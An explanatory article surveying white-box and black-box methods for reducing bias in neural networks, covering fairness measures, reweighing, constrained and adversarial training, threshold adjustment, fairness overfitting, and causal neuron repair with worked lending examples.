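# White-box and black-box methods for reducing bias in neural networks

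## What bias in a neural network means, and what a method can see and change

Bias in a neural network is a systematic difference in its outputs between people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not determine a decision. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, cite studies in which some face-recognition algorithms were 10 or 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian or Black people than for white people. Small networks that process tabular data also have this problem. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, trained one on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 24.9 percentage points, and changing only the recorded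 sex changed the prediction for 10.3% of people.

Black-box methods for reducing bias use only the model's inputs and outputs, for example by rewording prompts or adjusting decisions afterwards. White-box methods read or change particular neurons, weights, layers or activations. Generic in-processing methods fall between the two, because they change the training objective or procedure but don't identify the internal parts behind the bias. The argument for white-box methods relies on neural networks having layers and being differentiable.

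### Layers and gradients

A simple network passes its input through a sequence of functions, which Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, call a computation chain. With x for the input (an applicant's income, savings and so on, as numbers) and y for the output score:

h1 = f1(x), h2 = f2(h1), …, y = fK(hK−1)

Each function is a layer. In the simplest kind, every neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The value that a neuron or a whole layer computes for a given input is its activation. Zhang and Sun's networks have five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons, so they compute 124 numbers between the application and the decision. The same principle applies to a large language model, although it computes far more numbers and some of its layers use several earlier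 results, so the layers form a graph rather than a chain.

Anyone who has the network can run it on an applicant and record the intermediate value h2. They can also replace h2 with a chosen value c and let the remaining layers compute the score from there, which researchers write as do(h2 = c). With a closed system, they can set only the input x.

Because the network is differentiable, we can measure how sensitive the score is to small changes inside it. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in h2 on the score is the product of the effects at each later step. If raising one activation slightly raises the next by twice as much, and that one raises the score by a tenth as much, the combined sensitivity is 0.2. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes how backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer from the output, storing intermediate values to avoid repeating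 work. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of the score to every input, activation and weight, whereas changing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used this kind of sensitivity to test language models for gender bias. They found a direction v in a hidden layer along which activations for feminine and masculine text differ, and estimated ∇f(h) · v, the rate at which the model's answer changes as the activation h moves along v. In a credit-scoring task with 1,000 applicant profiles, swapping the stated gender changed Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a "bad credit" verdict by 0.7 percentage points on average. Moving the activation along v gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated the worse risk. The two numbers are on different scales, because the slope depends on the length chosen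 for v, but a separate check supports the larger one. When the researchers replaced the stated gender with strongly male or female first names, the gap rose to 4.3 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the slope and the gender swap gave nearly the same figure, 1.2 and 1.3 points.

Gradients are a limited guide to repair. They describe only small changes, so a neuron with no measurable effect at its present value may still matter after a larger shift. Most measures of group bias also have no useful gradient, because they count decisions. The count stays fixed as a weight moves, then jumps when an applicant crosses the threshold. Savani and colleagues worked around this in two ways: they searched for better weights without gradients, and they trained a second network, a critic, to estimate the bias and followed its gradient instead.

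### Three measures of bias

Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. It equals P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the decision and A is the protected attribute. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a loan, and a network accepts 30 of the men and 10 of the women. The rates are 50% and 25%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The measure does not depend on which applicants would have repaid the loan.

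Equalised odds takes repayment into account. It requires both groups, here men and women, to get loans equally often among people who would repay (equal true positive rates) and among people who would default (equal false positive rates). Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, suggest it for lending, where a loan that someone cannot repay does lasting harm to their credit record. Studies often average the differences between the groups in these two rates into one number. If they keep the positive and negative signs, a gap against women in one rate can cancel a gap against men in the other.

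A network can satisfy one of these measures and fail the other. Suppose the 30 men and 10 women whom the network accepted are exactly the applicants who would repay. Equalised odds then holds, but the 25-point gap remains. If the bank closed the gap by accepting ten more women, it would be lending to ten of the 30 women who would default, and the false positive rate would be a third for women and zero for men.

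The last measure concerns individuals. It is the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances, meaning that the decision changes when only the protected attribute changes. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) calls this causal discrimination, because running software twice on records that differ in a single entry is a controlled experiment. The experiment doesn't require knowing the correct decision.

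A network can accept two groups at equal rates and still have a high share of discriminatory instances. Suppose half the men and half the women have savings above some line, and the network accepts men above the line and women below it. It accepts 30 of 60 men and 20 of 40 women, so the gap in acceptance rates is zero, but changing any applicant's sex would change the decision. Galhotra and colleagues give an example that seems closer to what a lender might do, in which software lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of the other group with the most savings.

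Conversely, a network that uses only savings has no discriminatory instances, but it reproduces the original 25-point gap if 30 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women have enough saved. Results on real data fall between these extremes. In Zhang and Sun's network for the German Credit dataset, the gap between the sexes was 3.1 points and the share of discriminatory instances was 7.8%. In their network for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the gap was 22.7 points, but the share was almost the same, at 7.6%.

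Part of this disagreement comes from the definitions, so better engineering cannot remove it. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. Suppose a model's scores differ between groups, and a correction T turns each score ŷ and group s into a new score so that the results no longer depend on group. Except in special cases, such as giving everyone the same score, T has to use s, because a correction based on the score alone would preserve the difference. So for some score ŷ, T(ŷ, s1) differs from T(ŷ, s2), and two people with identical features and scores get different results because of their group. In the savings example, the bank could lower the cutoff for women until 20 of the 40 qualify. Ten women would then get loans that men with the same savings would not. Each of those women would be a discriminatory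 instance, as would every man whose savings fall between the two cutoffs.

Zhang and Sun saw this with reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others. It narrowed the group gap in all ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute they tried, but raised the share of discriminatory instances in eight. However, stopping a network from using sex directly can improve both measures, and one method that changes the training objective improved both in eight of the ten combinations.

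### Three levels of access

How much someone can improve a network on any of these measures depends on their access to it, and papers define the levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and study outputs. White-box access also covers weights, activations, gradients and further training, and grey-box access is anything partial. The paper treats access to training data and documentation as a separate category. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) uses the same three grades of model access. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for the logs and prompts that a company holds when it deploys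 another company's model.

Writers on fairness more often sort methods by when they are applied. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing changes the decisions of a finished model. Savani and colleagues added intra-processing, which uses a new dataset to change the weights of a trained network. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

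| Access | What the repairer can change | Usual name of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Prompts, decision thresholds, final decisions | Post-processing |
| Control of training | Training examples and their weighting, the objective, the training procedure | Pre-processing and in-processing |
| Reading and editing internals | Chosen weights, neurons or activations of a trained network | Intra-processing |

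The fit is loose, particularly in the bottom row. Waller and colleagues classify intra-processing as post-processing. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term for changes to a model's behavior when it generates text. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) specifies that intra-processing involves no additional training, which would exclude much of what Savani and colleagues meant by it.

Access to a network's internals also doesn't make a method targeted. Savani and colleagues' simplest technique multiplies every weight by random noise (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1), repeats this many times, and keeps the most accurate version whose bias is under a set limit. This requires full access to the weights but doesn't show which of them mattered. Generic in-processing methods similarly use gradients for every weight, but only to lower an overall objective.

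Adversarial training is also hard to classify as white-box or black-box. It trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the first model, and trains the first model to make that prediction fail. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, the adversary can use either the first model's outputs or an intermediate representation. An adversary attached to a hidden layer uses activations, as a white-box method does, but training still changes all the weights that feed that layer and doesn't identify which neurons carried the attribute.

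More access to a network's internals does not settle which measure of bias is right. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that statistical parity can require treating otherwise very similar people differently, which the law sometimes prohibits. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites the philosophical position that the conflict between group and individual fairness depends on the decision-maker's worldview and principles. An engineer who can read every weight in a lending network can work out how savings affect the score, but the lender, a legislature or a court has to decide whether a gap between groups that arises from savings is acceptable.

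### What "more targeted" would have to mean

The claim that white-box repair is more targeted than generic repair can be tested once it is split into four claims: (1) only a few parts of the network are responsible for the bias; (2) changing them reduces bias more than changing the same number of other parts; (3) behaviour unrelated to the protected attribute stays the same; and (4) the effect holds on inputs that were not used to design the repair.

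The share of neurons responsible for bias seems to vary a great deal, even among small networks of identical shape. Zhang and Sun forced each hidden neuron through a range of values and counted it as responsible if the bias was higher on average under those settings than in normal running. They found that 33 of the 124 neurons were responsible for bias by sex in the census data, 9.6% for bias by age in the German Credit data, and 107 (86.3%) for bias by sex and race together in COMPAS. Those 107 neurons had nearly equal effects, so there was no small group to target.

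The part of a network responsible for a bias is not necessarily the best part to change. The clearest evidence comes from research on facts stored in language models, not on bias. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the success of edits with the results of causal tracing, a technique for finding the activations that carry a fact. The tracing results and the choice of edited layer together explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer alone. A study of bias repair therefore needs a control that edits other parts to the same extent.

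*BiasFreeBench* (2025), a benchmark for reducing bias in language models' responses, describes bias as hard to erase fully from the weights without affecting general knowledge. Overall accuracy is a crude check of whether unrelated behaviour has survived. Cyberey and colleagues used a finer check in their credit-scoring audit, computing how much of the variation in the model's output each financial variable, such as credit history, accounts for. Among the most influential variables, these shares changed by at most 0.01 when they shifted the internal gender direction, and by up to 0.07 when they inserted first names into the prompt. They measured bias without repairing it, but the same calculation would work before and after a repair.

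New inputs may be the hardest test, because a model can respond to the same attribute in opposite ways depending on how the text conveys it. In simulated trials, Cyberey and colleagues asked Saul-7B, a language model trained on legal text, to convict or acquit a defendant based on one quoted utterance. When dialect was the only sign of race, the conviction rate was 2.9 percentage points higher for African American speech than for mainstream white speech. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the rate was 14.7 points lower for Black speakers. A repair tuned on prompts that state race would raise conviction rates for Black defendants, and could widen the gap for those the model identifies by dialect alone.

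## Methods that leave the network's internals alone

Pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing can all reduce bias without identifying the neurons or weights that produce it.

### Changing the training data

Reweighing keeps every training example but makes some count more than others. Suppose a bank trains a network on its past decisions, and these match the earlier lending example: the bank accepted 30 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women. If acceptance had nothing to do with sex, accepted women would make up P(woman) × P(accepted) = 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of all applicants. Their actual share is 0.10. Reweighing gives each example the ratio of these two shares:

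w = P(group) P(label) / P(group, label)

| Applicants | Number | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Accepted men | 30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 30 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

The 10 accepted women now count as 16 people and the 30 rejected women as 24, so the women's acceptance rate in the data becomes 40%. The men's rate also becomes 40% (24 out of 60). Training then goes ahead as usual, except that each example's loss is multiplied by its weight.

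However, a network trained on balanced data can still be biased. If savings perfectly predict the bank's past decisions, a flexible network can fit every example regardless of how the examples are weighted, and the 25-point gap returns.

### Changing the objective

Constrained training makes fairness part of the optimisation problem. Let err(h) be the error rate of a classifier h, and g(h) the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. The task is to minimise err(h) while keeping g(h) at or below some tolerance ε. The Lagrangian combines the two:

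L(h, λ) = err(h) + λ(g(h) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ sets how heavily L penalises a gap. The trainer searches for the classifier that minimises L, and raises λ whenever the gap exceeds ε. A second constraint of the same form limits gaps in the other direction.

Because g(h) counts decisions, it has no useful gradient. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes how the software library Fairlearn gets around this by reducing the problem to cost-sensitive classification, in which each decision has its own penalty. With 60 men and 40 women, accepting one more man widens the gap by 1/60 and accepting one more woman narrows it by 1/40, while each mistake adds 1/100 to the error rate. If λ is 0.1 and everything is multiplied by 100, a mistake adds 1 to the total penalty, accepting a man adds an extra 0.17, and accepting a woman subtracts 0.25. Any learning algorithm that can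 handle a separate penalty for each example can solve this problem.

Suppose the network estimates a probability p that "accept" is the correct label. Accepting a woman has an expected cost of (1 − p) − 0.25 and rejecting her has an expected cost of p, so the network should accept her when p is above 0.375. The cutoff for a man is 0.583. If the applicant's sex is an input to the network, constrained training therefore amounts to learning a different cutoff for each group.

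Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient algorithm alternates between training a classifier under the current penalties for violating the fairness constraints and adjusting those penalties. It outputs a random mixture of the classifiers it trained. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) shows why a mixture can be necessary. When two constraints conflicted, training oscillated between violating one and violating the other, and no single network satisfied both.

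Neural networks are more often trained with a smooth penalty. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) studies MinDiff, the main method of this kind in Google's TensorFlow toolkit. MinDiff minimises LP + λLM, where LP is the ordinary loss and LM is the distance between the scores the network gives to the two groups, counting only people whose correct label is favourable. The user sets the weight λ by hand.

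Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty with an adversary, the second network described earlier. If LA is the adversary's loss, the two networks pursue opposed goals:

Adversary: minimise LA

Predictor: minimise LP − αLA

The number α sets how much weight the predictor's training gives to making the adversary fail. If the adversary receives only the decision, training pushes the predictor towards statistical parity. If the adversary also receives the correct label, the predictor is not penalised for revealing what the label already reveals about group, so training pushes it towards equalised odds.

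The adversary can fail to predict gender without either group being better off. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) attached an adversary to the features of a face-recognition network, and the accuracy of gender prediction fell from 97% to that of a constant guess. Recognition accuracy had been 94.1% for men and 89.5% for women. Applying the adversarial penalty to men's images shrank the gap from 4.6 points to 1.8, but only because accuracy fell more for men, to 87.7%, than for women, to 85.9%. Applying it to women's images widened the gap to 8.4 points.

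### Changing the decisions

A finished network usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff. If the aim is only to treat people who would repay equally, the lender can pick cutoffs τ0 and τ1 for the two groups by trying many pairs on held-out data. It keeps the pair with the lowest error among those that satisfy

|FNR0(τ0) − FNR1(τ1)| ≤ Δ

where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of good borrowers whom the lender rejects, and Δ is the largest gap it will tolerate.

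Equalised odds is harder, because the false positive rates must match too, and often no pair of cutoffs matches both rates. Suppose the network accepts 80% of the men who would repay and 20% of the men who would default, but the cutoff that accepts 20% of the women who would default accepts only 60% of the women who would repay. The lender can equalise the rates by ignoring the scores of a random third of the men and accepting 20% of that group by lottery. Men who would repay then have a 60% chance of acceptance (two thirds of 80%, plus one third of 20%), and the rate for men who would default stays at 20%. This method equalises the rates entirely by discarding information about men, and the scores for women are no more informative than before.

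Real software uses these lotteries. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) got different decisions from identical runs of Fairlearn's threshold tool and traced the differences to a random number generator whose seed was not set.

Reject-option classification changes decisions only in uncertain cases, where scores fall within a band around the decision boundary, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Inside the band, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone else gets the unfavourable one. If women are the disadvantaged group among loan applicants, a woman with a score of 0.45 gets the loan and a man with 0.55 does not. In effect, the cutoffs are 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. Everyone inside the band is therefore a discriminatory instance, because changing only their sex would reverse the decision.

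### Flip fine-tuning and anti-bias prompts

Engineers working with large pretrained models often use two simpler methods. The first, flip fine-tuning, copies the training records, changes the protected attribute in each copy, keeps the label, and trains the model further. For example, if a bank rejected a woman, the copy describes an otherwise identical man whom it also rejected. If the model scores the two differently, at least one score is further from their shared label than it needs to be, so training reduces the model's dependence on sex. In text, changing the attribute means swapping pronouns, names and similar cues, and it is easy to miss some.

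This method addresses discriminatory instances directly and the group gap only indirectly. It would leave the savings-only network from the first section unchanged, with its 25-point gap. The copies also preserve any unfairness in the original labels. Researchers have since used the method as a baseline for evaluating neuron repair.

An anti-bias prompt is an instruction, such as "do not consider the applicant's sex or race", added to the model's input. It is the easiest method to apply because it changes no weights and works on models available only through an API. However, it isn't guaranteed to work, and such instructions have failed in realistic hiring tests.

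Prompts can also contain worked examples. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 16 past cases with their outcomes before asking it to judge a new one, and compared eight ways of choosing the cases. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the model without examples had a statistical parity difference of 60.8 points between racial groups, about twice that of conventional classifiers. The best selection method reduced this difference to 11.1 points. It used an evolutionary search and drew all 16 cases from the disadvantaged group, all with favourable outcomes. But eight conventional methods averaged 11.6 points on the same task with higher accuracy, and across all six tasks their average difference was 48.3% smaller than that of the prompting methods.

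The ranking on the census data stayed the same with four stronger models, including GPT-5, although developers have released much better models since. Earlier studies had reached more favorable conclusions about prompting, and Li and colleagues attribute much of this to test sets with artificially equal numbers of each group and label. The gap was more than twice as large on the natural mix of census records.

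### The case for leaving the internals alone

These methods directly optimise the chosen measure, and most don't depend on a theory of how the network works. Group cutoffs, for example, work the same way on a decision tree as on a network with a trillion weights. They can also carry a simpler statistical guarantee than white-box repairs can offer. If a lender sets two cutoffs on a held-out sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women so that 40% of each group is accepted, the acceptance rates for men and women among new applicants from the same population should typically differ by no more than two or three percentage points, because choosing only two numbers leaves little room to fit noise.

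The strongest evidence comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). Cruz and Hardt ran thousands of evaluations on tabular data and found that adjusting the decisions of the most accurate available model matched or beat every other method they could test, at every trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They argue that earlier papers reported improvements over this baseline because of two errors. Some papers compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Others compared methods that satisfied the fairness constraint to different degrees. To make the methods comparable, Cruz and Hardt used "unprocessing", which roughly reverses a model's fairness adjustment to recover the unconstrained version.

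The calculation above may explain why simple cutoffs do so well. If the best constrained network behaves like an ordinary network with two cutoffs, elaborate training can't gain much over choosing the cutoffs directly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also found that post-processing gave better trade-offs than the other two stages for models trained on synthetic data with privacy protection.

### How often the methods backfire

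An earlier comparison, by Zhang and Sun in 2022, had much less favourable results. They applied nine methods (two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing) to ten combinations of network and protected attribute. In 18 of the 90 cases the group gap grew, mostly after in-processing or post-processing. On the census data, the equalised-odds adjustment improved fairness between the sexes by about 4% but worsened fairness between races by 20%. Zhang and Sun concluded that the method should be chosen case by case, using a causal analysis of which inputs and neurons are responsible for the bias.

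They acknowledge that part of the problem was scoring every method on acceptance rates, including methods designed to equalise error rates. As the lending example in the first section showed, closing the gap between groups in one of these rates can open a gap in the other.

Their accuracy figures are harder to accept. The untreated COMPAS network was right 72.7% of the time. They put the loss after reject-option classification at 35% in one passage, more than 40% in another and more than 30% in a third. If these are percentage points, even the smallest loss would leave the network less accurate than a coin toss, which looks more like a fault in the set-up (perhaps reversed labels) than an effect of reducing bias. Li and colleagues found no such loss in their COMPAS tests, which included a network with the same five hidden layers. Reject-option classification cut the gap by sex from 28.4 points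 to 5.7, while average accuracy went from 64.6% to 64.7%. On the census data, however, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.6%.

The methods also backfire less often in the newer results. In Li and colleagues' study, two of the 48 combinations of conventional method and task produced a larger statistical parity difference than the untreated models. These results are averages over four types of model and three splits of the data, so they could hide individual failures. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the model types separate and repeated each test 20 times. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions rose significantly in 164 of 256 cases and fell significantly in eight. The advantaged group's rate fell in 133 cases, so these methods mostly move favourable decisions from one group to the other.

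The measures still conflict, though. Seven of Li and colleagues' 48 combinations widened the gap in true positive rates. The clearest case is adversarial debiasing on the census data, which cut the gap in acceptance rates between the sexes from 18.1 points to 4.8 but raised the gap in true positive rates from 9.6 to 21.8. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* found the same tendency in tests of Fairlearn and a similar library, AIF360.

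Results for images are weaker. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested methods on seven image datasets, looking for improvements that didn't lower accuracy for any group. Many methods did not reliably beat an ordinary network with a carefully chosen optimiser and learning rate. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, was the exception. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) summarises an older comparison of 13 methods on images that also favoured changes to the training data. The success of simple cutoffs on tables may therefore not carry over to images.

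None of these newer comparisons retests Zhang and Sun's other finding, that all three post-processing methods increased the number of discriminatory instances. The average increase was about 24% for equalised odds, 19% for a variant that preserves calibrated scores, and more than 18% for reject-option classification, which increased the number in all ten combinations. There is less reason to doubt this result, because group-specific rules should have this effect.

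### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A network with enough weights can memorise its training data. In the lending example, it would accept exactly the 40 people whose records say "accept". Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate zero for both sexes, so a penalty for violating equalised odds would be zero and would stop influencing training, no matter how the network treated new applicants. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness". They note that a penalty for violating statistical parity would remain active, because a memorising network reproduces the 25-point gap in the labels.

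They tested the explanation on photographs of celebrities, training networks of different widths to recognise blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. In a narrow network that couldn't memorise the photographs, MinDiff reduced the gap in false negative rates from 48.8 points to 37.1. In the widest network, it reduced the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6. In a network large enough to memorise the photographs, the loss and the gap on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, so MinDiff had nothing left to correct.

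Cherepanova and colleagues had earlier reported a more alarming result from chest X-rays, but their data suggest that the equalised-odds penalty they tested more likely had no effect than did harm. They measured the difference between the sexes in AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. With the penalty, the average difference was 0.002 in training and 0.087 on test images, compared with 0.047 on test images for an untreated network. The test set had only 234 images, spread over five diseases and two sexes. On a validation set of about 45,000 images, the difference was 0.007 both with and without the penalty.

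Cherepanova and colleagues tried moving the penalty to held-out data, but this did not solve the problem. The average difference on the test images was 0.091, probably because the network had now fitted the held-out images as well. The same failure appeared on a larger test set when the researchers trained a face-recognition network to separate women's faces more widely. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training data, but it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 on people who were not in the training data.

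One penalty in the X-ray study did narrow the difference between the sexes on test images by equalising their average loss. For lung consolidation, one of the five conditions, the difference fell from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew.

If memorisation is the cause, preventing it should help, and it did in Veldanda and colleagues' experiments. They tried early stopping, penalising large weights, and "flooding", which reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a set level, to keep it above zero. To compare the results, they adjusted each network's cutoffs until the gap was at most ten points and then measured its error. For the widest network, the error was 5.76% without MinDiff and 6.07% with it. Adding early stopping to MinDiff reduced the error to 4.70%, and adding flooding reduced it to 4.67%. On a second dataset, of birds against land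 or water backgrounds, flooding helped little and early stopping worked better.

Statistical parity penalties can also fail on new data, for a different reason. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS with three such penalties. All showed a larger gap on new defendants than on the training data, especially when they had few examples, and in some cases the difference was twice that of ordinary training. Laakom and colleagues derived an upper bound on it. For n training examples, with n0 and n1 in the two groups, the bound is roughly

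√(n/2 × I) × (1/(n0 + 2) + 1/(n1 + 2))

where I measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training examples. Memorisation raises I, and imbalance raises the second factor. With 100 people that factor is 0.038 if the groups are equal and 0.094 if they are 90 and 10. For equalised odds the smallest combination of group and label matters most, which in the lending example is the ten accepted women.

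The bound suggests that drawing half of every training batch from each group would help. With 2,500 training examples, this cut one method's gap by sex on new data from 0.026 to 0.003. Another method's gap fell only slightly, from 0.136 to 0.126.

Two studies report constraints that did carry over to new data. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* used a network with 201 hidden neurons on COMPAS, and the racial gap in true positive rates narrowed significantly on the test set. *Equal Improvability* (2022) responds directly to Cherepanova and colleagues, using a large network trained on German Credit data. It measured whether rejected applicants in each group could reach acceptance with similar effort, and reported no overfitting. However, that network still misclassified about 13% of its training examples, so it had not memorised them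 and did not test the mechanism Veldanda and colleagues describe. For two of the three methods, the disparity was also about three times as large on test data as in training (0.049 against 0.018, and 0.047 against 0.015), with wide margins of error.

Group cutoffs are less exposed to memorisation if they are chosen on data the network has not seen. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations, ranging from criminal justice to farm lending, and fitted the cutoffs on the training data. The tool narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points. In each of the other five, either fitting the cutoffs on held-out data or leaving out very small groups reversed the result. Where the original gap was below five points, the tool widened it in three cases out of four.

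## Finding and repairing the neurons behind biased decisions

Neuron repair looks for the neurons in a trained network that contribute most to its bias and changes only those. Researchers have mostly tried it on tabular data, using networks with 100 to 150 neurons, which are small enough to test every neuron in turn. If white-box repair is more targeted than generic repair, the difference should be easiest to see in these networks.

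### The network as a causal model

In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes, and outside variables supply the randomness. A feed-forward network, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, is exactly such a model. Each neuron's activation is a known function of the previous layer's activations, and the randomness comes from who happens to apply. A medical researcher has to estimate such functions from data and correct for common causes, such as age affecting both who takes a drug and who recovers. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) note in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* that interventions on a feed-forward network don't need this correction.

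The intervention do(h = c) holds a neuron's activation h at c while the applicants stay the same. Looking only at applicants for whom h happens to equal c is different. If h tends to be high for men, the applicants with a high h will mostly be men, with men's typical savings and jobs, so any pattern among them mixes the effect of h with the effects of those characteristics.

For a neuron that is either on or off, the average causal effect on an outcome y is

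E[y | do(h = 1)] − E[y | do(h = 0)]

To study bias, y has to measure unfairness. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) define y = |N(x) − N(x′)|, where x and x′ are inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and N is the network's score for the favourable outcome. To estimate the average y, they pair each input in a large sample with a copy in which the protected attribute is different, run both with h held at c, and average y over the pairs. If three applicants' scores change by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.03 when only their sex changes, the estimate is 0.05.

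The result of the intervention is exact for any one applicant, but the model represents only the network's arithmetic and does not represent the society that produced the applicants. Sun and colleagues draw each input feature independently, so the women in their samples have the same savings as the men on average. A network that uses only savings would show no bias on these samples, even though it produces a 25-point gap among the real applicants in the lending example. This probably explains why their census network starts with a gap between the sexes of only 1.3 points, whereas Zhang and Sun measured 24.9 points on a network trained for the same task.

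### How CARE repairs a network

Sun and colleagues' method, CARE (causality-based repair), first checks whether the network breaks a fairness limit, such as a gap of one percentage point. If so, it computes E[y | do(h = c)] for every hidden neuron, selects neurons from the top of the ranking (up to 10% of the total), and searches for better weights for them without adding or removing neurons.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which imitates the movement of flocks and shoals. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of candidate weights for the selected neurons. At every step, a particle keeps some of its previous motion and is also drawn towards the best weights that it and the whole swarm have found:

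v ← 0.8v + r1(p − w) + r2(g − w)

w ← w + v

Here w is the particle's current weights, v is its velocity, p is its own best position so far, g is the swarm's best, and r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. According to the paper, every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Every velocity term in these formulas would then be zero and the swarm would never move, so the software presumably adds some initial spread.

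The best weights are those that minimise

(1 − α) × (share of discriminatory instances) + α × (error rate)

The search needs no gradient, so it can work directly with a count of discriminatory instances. The user chooses α. At α = 0.8, a change that lowers accuracy by one percentage point is worthwhile only if it lowers the share of discriminatory instances by more than four.

In the paper's running example, a census network has 139 neurons and a gap of 1.30 points between the sexes, slightly over the limit. CARE drew 12,400 samples and took 120 seconds to score the neurons. A few stood out, including the 11th neuron in the third hidden layer and the third neuron in the fifth. CARE selected 13 neurons and ran the swarm search with α = 0.8. The search stopped at the 17th step, after ten steps without improvement. By then the gap had fallen to 0.7 points and accuracy had fallen from 0.88 to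 0.86.

Sun and colleagues repeated this for six combinations of network and protected attribute, using three networks of 139 to 146 neurons. Unfairness fell by 61.9% on average and accuracy by 1.7%. An earlier method, which approximates the network with a Markov chain to find sensitive neurons, reduced unfairness by 45.1% and accuracy by 2.2%. CARE's results varied widely. In the German Credit network, the gap between age groups fell from 6.6 points to 0.05, but the gap between the sexes fell only from 5.2 points to 3.7. Three of the six repaired networks still exceeded the one-point limit.

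The German Credit network was 100% accurate before and after repair. Zhang and Sun's network for this dataset was only 63.3% accurate, so Sun and colleagues may have measured accuracy on records that their network had memorised. If so, the 100% figure doesn't show how accurately the repaired network would classify new applicants.

### What the causal scores pick out

A network with two neurons is enough to test whether CARE's score identifies the neuron that causes the bias. Let the network's output be N = h1 + h2, where h1 is the applicant's qualification and h2 is their group, 0 or 1. All the bias passes through h2, so two equally qualified people from different groups get outputs that differ by 1.

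If we fix h2 at any value, both people get the same score, so E[y | do(h2 = c)] = 0. If we fix h1, their scores still differ, so E[y | do(h1 = c)] = 1. The neuron that encodes the group, h2, therefore has the lower value. A method that ranks neurons from high to low would select h1, which does not contribute to the bias.

Sun and colleagues don't specify which way they sort the scores or what value of c they use. Their pseudocode takes the "top" 10%, which suggests they sort from high to low. A better score for this network would be the unfairness of the untouched network minus its unfairness with the neuron held fixed. This score is 1 for h2 and 0 for h1.

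Zhang and Sun do measure each neuron's effect against the untouched network, but they look for the opposite change. In their test, described in the first section, a neuron counts as responsible if fixing it at evenly spaced values across its range raises the average bias. Neither neuron in the example is responsible by this rule, because fixing h1 leaves the difference at 1 and fixing h2 reduces it to 0.

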